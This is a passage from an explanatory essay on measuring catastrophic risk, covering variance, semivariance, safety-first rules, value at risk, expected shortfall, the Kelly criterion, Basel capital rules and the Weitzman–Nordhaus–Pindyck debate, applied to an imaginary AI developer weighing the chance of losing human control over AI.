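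Variance is therefore still defined for market returns, but investors learn it slowly. With α = 3, they need about eight times as much data to halve the error in their estimate, compared with four times under the bell curve. Even if they knew the variance exactly, they could not infer from it alone how likely extreme losses are. If LTCM's monthly returns had followed a Student's t distribution with α = 3 and the same $206 million standard deviation, a loss as bad as August's would come about once in 230 years, compared with once in 1,600 trillion years under the bell curve.

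### When spreading risk makes it worse

LTCM's diversification failed because its positions fell together. Rustam Ibragimov proved in 2009 that diversification can fail to reduce value at risk even when the risks are independent, if their tails are heavy enough.

The reasoning follows from stability. The sum of n independent draws from a symmetric stable distribution has the same distribution as one draw multiplied by n^(1/α). An equal split puts 1/n of the money into each risk, so the portfolio's return behaves like one draw multiplied by n^(1/α − 1). Every loss threshold, including value at risk at any confidence level, changes by that factor:

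| Tail index α | Split over 2 risks | Split over 10 risks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (bell curve) | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 |

Diversification can reduce risk even when variance is infinite. It still helps when the tail exponent α is 1.5, though less than under a normal distribution. At α = 1 it has no effect, and below 1 it increases the loss. Splitting the money between two risks halves the damage each can do but doubles the number of risks. When α is 0.5, a loss twice as large is only 29 percent less likely, so the added chance of a huge loss outweighs the benefit of halving the stake.

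Share returns are far from this region, and strictly speaking, every loss of money has a maximum. If losses have a maximum, spreading them over enough independent risks eventually helps again, but the number of risks needed can be very large when that maximum is high.

A catastrophe can produce a similar reversal without any power law. Suppose a developer runs ten projects, each with a 1 percent chance of a failure that ends everything. If they share one design and fail only together, the chance of ruin is 1 percent. If they are independent, it is 9.6 percent. The number of failures has the same average in both cases, but a tenth of the variance when the projects are independent. Someone minimising that variance would therefore choose independent projects, despite their nearly tenfold higher chance of ruin. Independence helps in Krakovna's argument for varied safety research because only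 one project has to succeed, whereas here all ten have to avoid failure.

### Daily prices and outside rescuers

An AI developer could repeat LTCM's mistake by assuming that a correlation seen in ordinary times will hold in a crisis. The imaginary lab's hedge, for example, is useless if the correlation behind it disappears in the worst year. But the fund had several advantages that a developer facing catastrophe would lack.

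The President's Working Group found that LTCM's managers could see from daily prices that the fund was in trouble well before its capital ran out. Outsiders knew much less, because LTCM disclosed little and each trading partner knew mainly its own contracts. An AI developer's own managers are closer to the outsiders' position. Tests and minor incidents give them some warning, but nobody knows how to estimate the hazard from them.

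LTCM's own loss was also bounded. Its investors could lose only what they had put in, and the fund estimated that a default would cost its 17 largest trading partners another $3 billion to $5 billion. The wider damage might have been much greater, though economies could still have recovered from it. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, thought the failure could have harmed the economies of many nations if markets had seized up.

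The fund was also rescued by firms that had the money and a reason to act, since some of them stood to lose $300 million to $500 million each. The firms sold the portfolio gradually, finishing in December 1999. The premium on Royal Dutch shares, which had risen above 17 percent during the crisis, disappeared in the spring of 2001, so anyone able to hold that trade long enough would have made a profit. If humans permanently lost control over AI, no outside group would have the power to step in, and waiting would not restore that control.

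## Shortfall and safety-first rules as replacements for variance

LTCM's trades made small, steady profits at the risk of an occasional huge loss. Variance can't distinguish that pattern from its mirror image. Compare three gambles:

- (a) an even chance of 0 percent or +20 percent
- (b) a 99 percent chance of +11.0 percent and a 1 percent chance of −89.5 percent
- (c) a 99 percent chance of +9.0 percent and a 1 percent chance of +109.5 percent

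Each gamble has a mean of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 10 percent, so mean-variance theory ranks them equal whatever the value of λ. Few people would agree, because the worst outcome of (c) is a gain of 9 percent, while (b) carries a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing nearly everything. Economists and bank regulators have proposed several replacements for variance, and gamble (b) is a good test of them.

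### A catastrophe in the imaginary lab

Suppose the lab with three uses of compute also faces a 1 percent chance each year of a catastrophic loss equal to its whole budget, independent of its ordinary returns. A catastrophe with probability p and loss L, measured as a multiple of the budget, adds L²p(1 − p) to the variance. With p = 0.01 and L = 1, the lab's standard deviation rises only from 35.2 to 36.5 percent. Moving 3 percent of its compute from deployment to capability research would have about the same effect. A 2 percent chance of catastrophe raises the standard deviation to 37.8 percent.

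The best split doesn't change, because an independent catastrophe has no covariance with any use of compute. With λ = 2, the lab would give up about 2 percent of its budget to remove the 1 percent chance of catastrophe, half for the expected loss and half for the variance.

If the lab instead counts everyone's losses, and a catastrophe costs 100 times its budget, the standard deviation is about ten times the budget, and ordinary variation in all three uses accounts for only about 0.1 percent of the variance. The table shows what a lab with a budget of $10 billion and λ = 2 would pay to cut the yearly chance of catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.99 percent.

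| Loss the lab counts | Standard deviation | Worth of the cut |
|---|---|---|
| One budget | 36.5% of a budget | $2 million |
| A hundred budgets | 996% of a budget | $9.9 billion |

The second payment is probably too high, because society is much richer than one lab and should use a smaller λ for the same loss. But even with λ = 0, where only the expected loss matters, the cut is worth $1 million in the first case and $100 million in the second. Variance can therefore reflect a catastrophe if the calculation includes the full loss, but a developer with limited liability has no financial reason to include it.

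Even with the full loss entered, variance doesn't distinguish gains from losses. A 1 percent chance of gaining a hundred budgets has the same variance as a 1 percent chance of losing them. Under the formula with λ = 2, the lab would give up 98 budgets to avoid the chance of that gain.

### Counting only the bad outcomes

Semivariance is the average squared deviation below the mean, with every outcome above the mean counted as zero. Markowitz gave it a chapter in his 1959 book on portfolio selection and argued that it tends to produce better portfolios than variance. He kept variance as his main measure partly because it is much easier to compute. A portfolio's variance can be calculated from the variances and covariances of its assets, but its semivariance depends on which outcomes fall below the portfolio's mean, and those change with how the money is divided among the assets.

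The semivariance is 50 squared percentage points for gamble (a), 99 for (b) and 1 for (c), which ranks them sensibly but reveals little about how bad the worst outcome is. An even chance of +24.1 percent or −4.1 percent has the same mean and semivariance as gamble (b), though its largest possible loss is 4.1 percent. Semivariance also can't exceed variance, so it can't make the lab's catastrophe look any larger than variance does.

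### Roy's disaster level

The economist Andrew Roy proposed a different rule in 1952, the same year as Markowitz's first paper. Under his safety-first rule, an investor names a disaster level d and chooses the portfolio with the smallest chance of a return at or below it. If d is −50 percent, that chance is 1 percent for gamble (b) and zero for the other two.

Calculating the chance exactly requires the full distribution of returns. Roy assumed that investors know only the mean and variance, so he used Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any outcome can fall far from its mean:

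chance of a return at or below d ≤ σ² / (μ − d)²

For d = −50 percent, the limit is (10/60)², or 2.8 percent, for all three gambles, so the usable form of the rule doesn't distinguish them either. The limit at least doesn't understate the risk for gamble (b), whereas a bell curve with the same mean and variance would put that risk at one in a billion.

Minimising this limit means maximising (μ − d)/σ, and the result is always a portfolio on Markowitz's efficient frontier. The disaster level d takes the place of λ. The imaginary lab would choose its original split if it set d at +2.9 percent. With d at −50 percent, it would put 87 percent of its compute into safety research, because those returns vary least.

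Roy's rule in its exact form ignores how far a return falls below the disaster level. This is a weakness for an investor, since losing 51 percent is much better than losing everything. It matters less for an irreversible catastrophe, where the main question is whether it happens. The rule would also sacrifice any amount of expected return for a slightly lower chance of disaster. A fixed cap on that chance, such as a monthly limit on the risk of catastrophe, lets the developer seek higher returns as long as the risk stays below the cap.

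### Value at risk and expected shortfall

At the 95 percent level, value at risk ignores how bad the worst 5 percent of outcomes are, so the 1 percent chance of a large loss in gamble (b) has no effect on it. Value at risk for (b) is negative, meaning a gain of 11.0 percent, which makes (b) look like the safest of the three gambles. It stays at that value until the confidence level passes 99 percent, then jumps to a loss of 89.5 percent.

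Expected shortfall averages the whole of the worst 5 percent. For gamble (b), that consists of the 1 percent chance of losing 89.5 percent and another 4 percent in which the investor gains 11.0 percent:

(1 × 89.5 − 4 × 11.0) / 5 = 9.1 percent

At the 99 percent level, only the disaster remains in the average, so the expected shortfall is 89.5 percent.

| Measure | Gamble (a) | Gamble (b) | Gamble (c) |
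|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Square root of semivariance | 7.1% | 9.9% | 1.0% |
| Chance of losing at least half | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| Value at risk, 95% | 0 | gain of 11.0% | gain of 9.0% |
| Expected shortfall, 95% | 0 | loss of 9.1% | gain of 9.0% |
| Expected shortfall, 97.5% | 0 | loss of 29.2% | gain of 9.0% |
| Expected shortfall, 99% | 0 | loss of 89.5% | gain of 9.0% |

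The confidence level determines whether expected shortfall ranks (b) as safer or riskier than an ordinary investment. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation has an expected shortfall of 10.6 percent at the 95 percent level, slightly more than (b)'s. At 97.5 percent, the bell curve's figure is 13.4 percent, less than half of (b)'s. Someone worried about a disaster with a 1 percent chance should therefore look at the worst 1 percent of outcomes, and at a smaller fraction for a rarer disaster.

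### What a measure of risk should do

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that any measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all four "coherent":

- If one position never does worse than another, it is not riskier.
- Adding a certain amount of cash reduces the risk by that amount.
- Doubling a position doubles its risk.
- The risk of two positions together is no greater than the sum of their separate risks.

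Standard deviation lacks the first property, since Borch's lottery ticket B has a higher standard deviation than ticket A even though it never pays less. Value at risk lacks the last property, subadditivity. Suppose an investor splits the money equally over six independent copies of gamble (b). The chance that at least one goes wrong is now above 5 percent, at 5.9 percent, so 95 percent value at risk changes from a gain of 11.0 percent to a loss of 5.7 percent. Expected shortfall at the same level falls from 9.1 to 6.2 percent, as it should when an investor diversifies.

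David Heath, who co-wrote the paper, complained in a talk on the same subject, *Coherent Measures of Risk*, that value at risk can discourage diversification and doesn't let a firm allocate risk limits among its activities. The six gambles illustrate both complaints. If six teams each held one gamble, every team would report no loss at the 95 percent level, but the firm as a whole would still have a loss at that level. With a subadditive measure, limits on the teams would guarantee a limit on the whole firm.

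These properties suit some losses better than others. LTCM's positions were so large that it couldn't sell them without moving prices, so doubling them would probably have more than doubled the risk. Subadditivity concerns losses that add up, but a developer whose ten projects each have a 1 percent chance of ending everything can't add up their separate results. It has to calculate expected shortfall from the final outcome. At the 95 percent level, the expected shortfall is a total loss if the projects are independent. If they share a design and can only fail together, four fifths of the worst 5 percent of outcomes involve no catastrophe.

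### Choosing a portfolio by its shortfall

Expected shortfall looks awkward to minimise, because changing the portfolio also changes which outcomes are in its worst 5 percent. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (2000), found a way round this. For a loss L and a confidence level q, expected shortfall is the lowest value, over all thresholds a, of

a + (average of max(L − a, 0)) / (1 − q)

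The formula adds a threshold to the average excess over it, multiplied by 20 when q is 95 percent. For gamble (b), a threshold of 0 gives 17.9 percent and a threshold of −20 percent gives 180 percent. The lowest value, 9.1 percent, is the expected shortfall, and it occurs at a threshold of −11.0 percent, which is the value at risk. A computer can search for the best threshold and the best portfolio at the same time, so one calculation gives both the expected shortfall and the value at risk. If the investor lists possible outcomes as separate scenarios, the problem becomes a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even when it is very large.

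Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the method to gambles with a few possible outcomes. Expected shortfall is usually described as the average of the losses beyond the value at risk. For gamble (b) at the 95 percent level, that average would be 89.5 percent, because only one outcome lies beyond the value at risk. The general definition averages over the whole worst 5 percent, filling the remainder with the ordinary outcome, and gives 9.1 percent.

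If returns follow a bell curve, expected shortfall is a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, minus the mean. Minimising it then gives another portfolio on Markowitz's frontier, so switching to expected shortfall matters only when someone adds outcomes that the bell curve leaves out. With bell-curve returns alone, the imaginary lab's expected shortfall at the 97.5 percent level is 54.6 percent. Adding the 1 percent chance of losing the whole budget raises it to about 67.5 percent. This 13-point increase is much easier to notice than the 1.3-point increase in standard deviation, but it appears only if the calculation includes the catastrophe and its probability.

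### The banks' change of measure

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets international standards for how much capital banks must hold against losses. Under rules from 1996, banks could use their own value-at-risk models to calculate how much capital their trading required. Many later suffered large trading losses in the 2008 financial crisis. The Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) concluded that the old measure had encouraged banks to take on the risk of rare, extreme losses, known as tail risk. A bank could hold a position like gamble (b) and need little capital for it.

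The committee proposed expected shortfall in 2012 and chose the 97.5 percent level the following year. Under a bell curve, this gives almost the same figure as the old rule's 99 percent value at risk: 2.34 standard deviations below the mean instead of 2.33. A bank whose returns follow a bell curve would therefore need about the same capital as before, while one holding gamble (b) would need much more. The Basel Committee (2016) adopted the change to capture tail risk and keep banks adequately funded under severe market stress. The current rulebook, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), requires banks that use their own models to calculate expected shortfall every day.

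Along with the new formula, the committee required banks to set their models using a period of severe stress, which addresses LTCM's mistake of measuring risk in calm years. It limited the credit banks could take for diversification, which can disappear in a crisis. It also dropped the assumption that a bank could sell or hedge any position within ten days, and set longer periods for risks that are harder to trade. *The market risk framework* (2019), published by the Basel Committee, estimated that the revised rules as a whole would raise capital requirements for market risk by 22 percent on average.

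Adoption has been slow. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), Canada and Japan had implemented the standards by mid-2024, but the EU twice postponed them, now until January 2027. The UK expects to apply the rules for banks' own models from 2028. In March 2026, 18 years after the crisis, the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) put a new version of the change out for comment in the United States.

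The Commission's main reason for the delays was that stricter rules would put EU banks at a disadvantage while other countries waited. In June 2026 it adopted a further measure to offset increases in capital requirements until the end of 2029. AI developers would face similar pressure if only some of them had to use a strict measure of risk.

### Limits of expected shortfall

Expected shortfall is accurate only if the estimated probability of the disaster is accurate. If an analyst believes that the chance of the loss in gamble (b) is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the 99 percent expected shortfall changes from a loss of 89.5 percent to a gain of 1.0 percent. Past data may not correct the mistake. Someone who watches gamble (b) for 50 years has a 61 percent chance of never seeing the loss. The record would then show a steady gain of 11.0 percent, with no variance, semivariance or shortfall.

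Banks are in a better position because they have daily results. In a year of 250 trading days, about six fall in the worst 2.5 percent, so a bank can soon compare its predictions with what happened. Some risks have too little data for this, so the Basel rules require a bank to find enough real prices for a risk before including it in its main model. Otherwise, the bank must hold capital against that risk under a separate calculation. AI catastrophe would fail such a test, since nobody has observed one. It is sensible to follow the Basel approach and treat catastrophe separately, with cautious assumptions, instead of estimating it from ordinary returns.

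Heavy tails cause another problem. For a power-law tail with index α, expected shortfall is α/(α − 1) times the value at risk at the same level:

| Tail index α | Variance | Expected shortfall as a multiple of value at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | finite | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | infinite | 3 |
| 1.1 | infinite | 11 |
| 1 or less | infinite | infinite |

Expected shortfall, unlike variance, is useful for distributions with a tail index α between 1 and 2. But near 1, it depends heavily on the exact value of α, which is hard to estimate from a few extreme events. When α is 1 or below, every portfolio exposed to the tail has an infinite expected shortfall, so the measure can't rank them.

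Even with good estimates, expected shortfall simply averages the losses in the tail. At the 95 percent level, gamble (b) counts as no worse than a 5 percent chance of losing 9.1 percent. Most investors could easily recover from a 9.1 percent loss, but an 89.5 percent loss might force them to stop investing.

### Repeating the risk

The measures so far describe one period, but an AI developer faces the risk of catastrophe every year. A yearly chance of 1 percent becomes a 39.5 percent chance over 50 years, because the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in all 50 years is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5 percent. The choice of period can also change the result. At that yearly chance, the 95 percent value at risk is zero over five years, when the total chance of catastrophe is 4.9 percent, and a total loss over six years, when the chance is 5.9 percent.

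Gamble (b) isn't quite a catastrophe in this sense, because an investor who loses 89.5 percent can get back to the starting point in about 22 years at 11.0 percent a year. No later gain could make up for a 100 percent loss. Suppose an investor gains 11 percent in each good year and has a 1 percent yearly chance of losing everything for good. After 50 years, the investor has a 60.5 percent chance of having 185 times the starting amount and a 39.5 percent chance of having nothing, for an average of 112 times the starting amount. As the years pass, the average keeps growing while the chance of having anything left shrinks towards zero.

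In 1956 the physicist John Kelly published a rule for repeated bets, now called the Kelly criterion. The rule is to maximise the average logarithm of wealth after each bet, which gives the highest long-run growth rate. Suppose a gambler can repeatedly bet at even odds with a 60 percent chance of winning. Staking everything each time gives the highest expected wealth, but leaves only a 0.6 percent chance of having any money after ten bets. Under the Kelly criterion, the gambler stakes 20 percent of current wealth each time, and that wealth typically grows by about 2 percent a bet.

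This criterion distinguishes the three gambles. If an investor repeatedly puts all their money into one of them, the long-run growth rate is 9.5 percent a year for (a), 8.4 percent for (b) and 9.7 percent for (c). The difference is much larger if the investor can borrow. With free borrowing and λ = 2, the mean-variance stake is five times the investor's capital for each gamble. At that stake, the first bad year for (b) would cost almost four and a half times what the investor owns. The Kelly stake is only 1.02 times the investor's capital for (b), and has no upper limit for (a) and (c) because they can't lose money.

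The economist Paul Samuelson argued that maximizing the growth rate, as the Kelly criterion does, is the right goal only for someone whose utility is logarithmic. A more cautious person should bet less, even with a long time to invest. Many gamblers stake less than the Kelly amount, partly because they might have overestimated their chances of winning.

A gambler who follows the Kelly criterion avoids ruin by betting only part of their money, but an AI developer can't hold back part of the world from a permanent loss of human control. If catastrophe reduces wealth to zero, any option with even a tiny chance of it has an average log wealth of minus infinity. The criterion therefore strongly favors avoiding total ruin where that is possible, but when every option carries some risk, it can't rank a 1 percent chance of catastrophe above a 2 percent chance.

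Roy's original rule can still rank such options if the developer applies it to the chance of catastrophe over the whole period it cares about. Safety research then looks more valuable when its effects last. Cutting the yearly chance from 1 percent to 0.5 percent lowers the risk by half a percentage point in the first year, but over 50 years it lowers the risk from 39.5 to 22.2 percent. Over longer periods, even a low yearly chance adds up to near-certain ruin if it stays constant. But if the chance starts at 1 percent and falls by a tenth every year, the total risk over all future time is only 9.5 percent.

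## Weitzman's dismal theorem and the dispute over climate catastrophe

Expected shortfall and safety-first rules are only as good as the probability of disaster that goes into them. The best-developed argument about what to do when nobody has the data to estimate that probability comes from climate economics. The Harvard economist Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved what he called the dismal theorem, which shows that some fairly ordinary assumptions about learning and risk aversion can make protection against the worst outcomes infinitely valuable.

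Weitzman combined 22 studies of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, and added feedbacks such as methane from thawing permafrost. He estimated a 5 percent chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1 percent chance of warming above 20°C. He called these figures wildly uncertain, and the theorem doesn't depend on them.

### From an unknown spread to an infinite price

The model has two periods, today and roughly two centuries from now. Consumption, meaning the goods and services people use, is 1 today and C in the future, after any climate damage. Consumption growth is Y = ln C, so Y = 0 means no change and Y = −1 means a fall to 37 percent of today's level. People have constant relative risk aversion, so they would give up the same percentage of their consumption to avoid a given percentage gamble whether they are rich or poor. The number η measures this aversion, and for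 small risks it plays the same role as λ in the mean-variance formula.

With this kind of utility, an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η). If η is 2, it is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved. Weitzman asked how much people today would pay for one extra unit that is certain to arrive in the future:

price = β × average of C^(−η) = β × average of e^(−ηY)

Here β is a discount for the delay. If Y follows a bell curve with known mean μ and standard deviation s, the price is finite and equals β × e^(−ημ + η²s²/2). With η = 2, no average growth and no discount, the price is 1.08 when s is 0.2, 7.4 when s is 1, and 66 million when s is 3.

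Now suppose that nobody knows s. An analyst has n past observations of growth and a prior, or set of beliefs held before seeing the data, that gives each value of s a weight proportional to s^(−k). A larger k means more confidence that s is small. After the analyst uses the data to update the prior, the weight on large values of s falls roughly as s^(−(n+k)). If n + k is 10, s = 3 gets about 59,000 times less weight than s = 1, but the price at s = 3 is nearly 9 million times higher. As s increases further, the price keeps rising faster than the weight falls, so the average price is infinite.

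The same result appears in the distribution of growth itself. Averaging bell curves over all the possible values of s gives a Student's t distribution, which resembles a bell curve in the middle but has power-law tails. If x is the size of a fall in Y, the contribution of very large falls to the price is proportional to

e^(ηx) / x^(n+k), which tends to infinity as x grows

because an exponential eventually outgrows any power. A bell curve with a known s would put e^(x²/2s²) in the denominator, which does outgrow e^(ηx). More data increase n and delay the explosion, but no finite amount of data prevents it.

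This differs from the infinite variance that Mandelbrot proposed for market prices, since the variance of Y is finite whenever n + k is above 3. The infinity comes instead from how much people value consumption when they have almost none. With η = 2 and n + k = 10, the expression above falls until x reaches 5, where consumption is 0.7 percent of today's, and then rises. With n + k = 100, the turning point is at x = 50, where consumption is about 2 × 10⁻²² of today's. Nobody could live on that, so the infinity depends on states in which the utility function no longer describes anyone's preferences.

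### A bound tied to survival

Weitzman avoided this problem by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which people die, and deriving it from the value they place on survival. Let V be the rate at which people trade consumption for a lower risk of death. If V is 100, a person would give up 1 percent of consumption to reduce the chance of dying by one in 10,000. With η = 2, the minimum is 1/(1 + V) of today's consumption. Weitzman took 100 as a rough figure for an individual life and thought the value for civilisation as a whole would be much higher.

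The price is now finite, but it depends on V. Enough data bring the price to its true value if V is fixed, but for any fixed amount of data, a large enough V makes the price as high as one likes. Weitzman therefore thought that making the price finite does not solve the problem, because nobody knows how to choose V.

He illustrated this with a simple case that has no tail at all, a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. With V = 1,000 and η = 2, people would pay about 83 percent of their consumption to avoid it. The general formula for η = 2 is qV/(1 + qV), where q is the probability of the catastrophe:

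| Value of survival V | Minimum consumption | Payment to avoid a 0.05% chance | Payment to avoid a 0.5% chance | Payment to avoid a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% of today's | 5% | 33% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 33% | 83% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 83% | 98% | 99.8% |

Under mean-variance theory with λ = 2, removing a 0.5 percent chance of losing all consumption is worth only about 1 percent of consumption. This differs greatly from Weitzman's answer because the mean-variance formula counts death as the loss of one period's consumption, while his counts it as a loss worth V times as much.

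A similar problem affects estimates of the damage from high temperatures. Economic models usually multiply consumption by 1/(1 + γT²), where T is the warming and γ is a constant fitted to the small losses expected at 2 or 3°C. Weitzman preferred e^(−γT²). If both formulas give a 2 percent loss at 2.5°C, they give losses of 7.5 and 7.8 percent at 5°C, but 57 and 73 percent at 20°C. Weitzman admitted that he couldn't prove his formula was better, but nobody could disprove it either.

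Weitzman wanted economists to put more effort into studying the worst scenarios and less into refining the likely ones, and to admit that their estimates might be badly wrong. He did not conclude that the world should spend everything on preventing climate change.

### What the theorem needs

Nordhaus (2010) thought the theorem's conditions were much more demanding than they looked. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, a draft companion to his 2011 article *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, he compared the problem to deciding how far from a fault line to allow buildings. A planner might choose 100 metres after considering earthquakes that happen once a century. Considering rarer earthquakes would usually change this distance a little, and still rarer ones would make no difference. Under the dismal theorem, the distance would grow to 200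 metres, then 400, then 1,000, and keep growing without limit as the planner considered rarer earthquakes.

For that to happen, the value of an extra unit of consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero, and very low consumption must be likely enough. Suppose the chance of consumption falling below a fraction c of its normal level is proportional to c^a. The price is infinite only if η is at least a, so a heavy tail isn't sufficient by itself.

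Nordhaus estimated this exponent from the economic history of 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, using ten-year periods in which output per person fell by about 15 percent or more. The exponent was about 4.2, and he considered a risk aversion of 4 or more unusually high. But for falls of more than 70 percent, which happened in a few countries at war, the exponent was only about 2.4, which puts the threshold within the usual range for η. National disasters are also an imperfect guide to a global one, because a ruined country can trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it.

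He also objected to a utility function that makes zero consumption infinitely bad. Under such a function, a $10 trillion project that could deflect an asteroid would be worth funding even if the chance of an impact were 10^(−1,000,000). But societies accept tiny risks of extinction when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

Perhaps his most useful objection is that Weitzman's model contains no policy. An infinite expected loss doesn't show that any particular action is worthwhile. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, they wouldn't affect the choice of an asteroid defence, however terrible they were.

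### Thin tails that also justify action

*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck 2010, final version 2011) compares two distributions for warming by the end of the century. Both give about a 10 percent chance of more than 4.5°C, but the chance of more than 10°C is 0.7 percent in the thin-tailed distribution and 4.1 percent in the heavy-tailed one. To keep the calculation simple, Pindyck assumes that T°C of warming multiplies consumption by 1/(1 + T), a 91 percent loss at 10°C.

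With η = 2, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is 13 under the thin tail and infinite under the heavy one. Pindyck then assumed that this value stops rising once consumption is low enough. It might still be very large, but he saw no sense in calling it infinite. His formulas give these results:

| Consumption at which the value stops rising | Expected value, thin tail | Expected value, heavy tail |
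|---|---|---|
| 20% of today's | 9.2 | 6.8 |
| 10% | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| 1% | 13.0 | 62.6 |
| 0.1% | 13.0 | 298 |
| It never stops | 13 | infinite |

In the first two rows, the thin tail justifies more spending than the heavy one, because it puts more probability on moderately severe warming. Pindyck concluded that even without a heavy tail, a small but significant chance of a very costly outcome is enough to justify a strong climate policy, provided that people can do something about it at a reasonable cost.

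The lower rows support Weitzman, though. The 1 percent and 0.1 percent levels are his minimums for V = 100 and V = 1,000. Lowering the minimum from 1 percent to 0.1 percent makes the answer nearly five times larger under the heavy tail and has no effect under the thin tail. Pindyck is right that a limit removes the infinity, but someone who believes in the heavy tail still has to justify a particular limit.

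### Which objections survive

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sorted the objections into three groups and found only one of them convincing.

The first group of objections concerns the difference between one extra unit of consumption and a whole policy. Critics including Larry Karp pointed out that only the first safe unit has infinite value. Once people have stored some consumption for the future, their consumption can no longer fall to zero, so another unit has a finite value and the best amount to store is less than everything. Millner agreed with the mathematics but doubted that anyone could store consumption safely against a climate catastrophe. If even the best policy leaves a heavy tail, the calculation can still diverge. The critics' objection would be weaker still for a permanent loss of human control over AI, since whoever took control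 could also take whatever people had saved.

The second group of objections is that the tail isn't really heavy. Another standard method of choosing the prior for s would produce a thin tail. Physics may also limit how much the planet can warm by any given date. Nordhaus suggested a ceiling of about 12°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide, based on 400,000 years of ice-core data. Millner answered that a limit on temperature doesn't limit the damage. The usual formulas leave people with some consumption even when the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood. If consumption can reach zero at some possible temperature, any positive chance of that makes expected utility minus infinity when η is 1 or more, even without a heavy tail.

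Millner accepted the objection to the utility function. Economists adopted constant relative risk aversion largely because it is convenient, and it was never meant for consumption near zero. Millner proposed a smooth alternative in which the value of an extra unit of consumption stays finite at zero, but it also has a parameter that someone must choose. In his example, the price changes by a factor of about 100 million as the parameter goes from 0.001 to 1, but changes little above 1.

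Choosing a utility function for a whole society is harder than choosing one for a person. Millner showed that society's total utility can diverge even if every individual's utility has a lower limit, because a tiny number of extremely cautious people can dominate the total. He also pointed out that Weitzman's model tracks average consumption and leaves out population. A catastrophe that leaves people almost nothing to consume would also kill most of them, so a model of it has to value the people who would no longer exist.

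### Several catastrophes at once

Even a good estimate of the value of preventing one catastrophe may be a poor guide when there are others. Pindyck imagined twelve possible catastrophes, each of which society would pay 10 percent of its income to prevent if it were the only one. Paying that much for each would take 120 percent of income. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, developed a rule for choosing which catastrophes to prevent, and found that society should not necessarily carry out every prevention project whose benefit exceeds its cost.

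Weitzman's formula can illustrate this. Suppose V is 100, η is 2, and there are five unrelated dangers, each with a 0.5 percent chance of ending everything. If only one of them existed, people would pay up to 33 percent of consumption to remove it, so a project costing 25 percent would be worthwhile. But if each project costs a quarter of whatever consumption is left, the best plan is to pay for only two. Paying for all five would leave people with 24 percent of their original consumption, worse off than if they had done nothing. Each project makes the next one more painful to pay for, even though the dangers are uncorrelated.

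The best set of prevention projects also depends, in a complicated way, on society's risk aversion and patience. Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?* reproduces a chart from Martin and Pindyck that shows this for seven dangers, including a virus, nuclear terrorism and climate change. A government that assessed AI risk separately from pandemics and nuclear war could therefore make the wrong choice about all three.

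### A heavy tail or a single outcome?

Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among possible disasters comparable to climate change, and Nordhaus mentioned "robotic enslavement" among exotic tail events. Neither analysed AI further. Weitzman worried less about asteroids because astronomers have records of their orbits and past impacts, which amounts to a large n. He also worried less about genetically modified crops because natural selection has already tried countless combinations of genes. That gives a reason to doubt a disaster before seeing any data, which amounts to a large k. Loss of control over AI has no record of past cases and no agreed theory implying that its probability is low.

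But the theorem may describe the wrong kind of uncertainty for AI. Warming can be 5, 10 or 20°C, and more warming does more damage. A permanent loss of human control is closer to a single event that either happens or doesn't. The loss would be enormous but limited, because people can't lose more than everything they have. Such an event has no tail index, and its variance is finite.

The description is imperfect because the size of the loss could vary. People might live comfortably after losing control, or they might all die, and the loss also depends on how much weight future generations get. Smaller AI disasters, such as cyberattacks or accidents in critical systems, vary widely in size and could well have a heavy tail. A reasonable model might use a heavy tail for these and treat loss of control as a separate event with its own probability.

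Uncertainty about the probability of a single event has a milder effect than uncertainty about s in Weitzman's model. In that model, the price rises exponentially with s, so even very unlikely values of s can dominate the average. Expected utility changes only linearly with the probability of a single event, so over one period only the average of the probabilities that someone considers possible matters. The expected loss is finite unless the utility function makes the event infinitely bad. In that case, every option with any chance of catastrophe looks equally bad, as it does under the Kelly criterion.

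Uncertainty about the probability of a catastrophe can still determine how much to pay to avoid it. Suppose an analyst is 90 percent confident that the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.1 percent, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is 10 percent. The average is 1.09 percent, and more than nine tenths of it comes from the higher estimate, which the analyst thinks is probably wrong. With V = 100, the payment to avoid the catastrophe for a year is 52 percent of consumption, compared with 9 percent if the yearly chance is certainly 0.1 percent.

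A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence, so the estimate depends heavily on the prior. If the analyst's prior treated every yearly probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after four years without a catastrophe the estimated chance for the next year would be one in six, or 17 percent. If the prior also included the equivalent of another hundred years without a catastrophe, the estimate would be 0.9 percent.

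Over longer periods, even the average is a poor summary. A constant yearly chance of 1.09 percent adds up to a 42 percent risk over 50 years. But if the yearly chance is either 0.1 or 10 percent, with the analyst's 90 to 10 odds, the risk is only 14 percent. Most of that risk lies in the less likely case, where the catastrophe would probably come early. Evidence that distinguished the two cases would therefore be very valuable, and an AI developer might learn more from spending compute on finding it than on a better estimate of next year's revenue.

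## Charles Jones's calculation of what reducing AI's existential risk is worth

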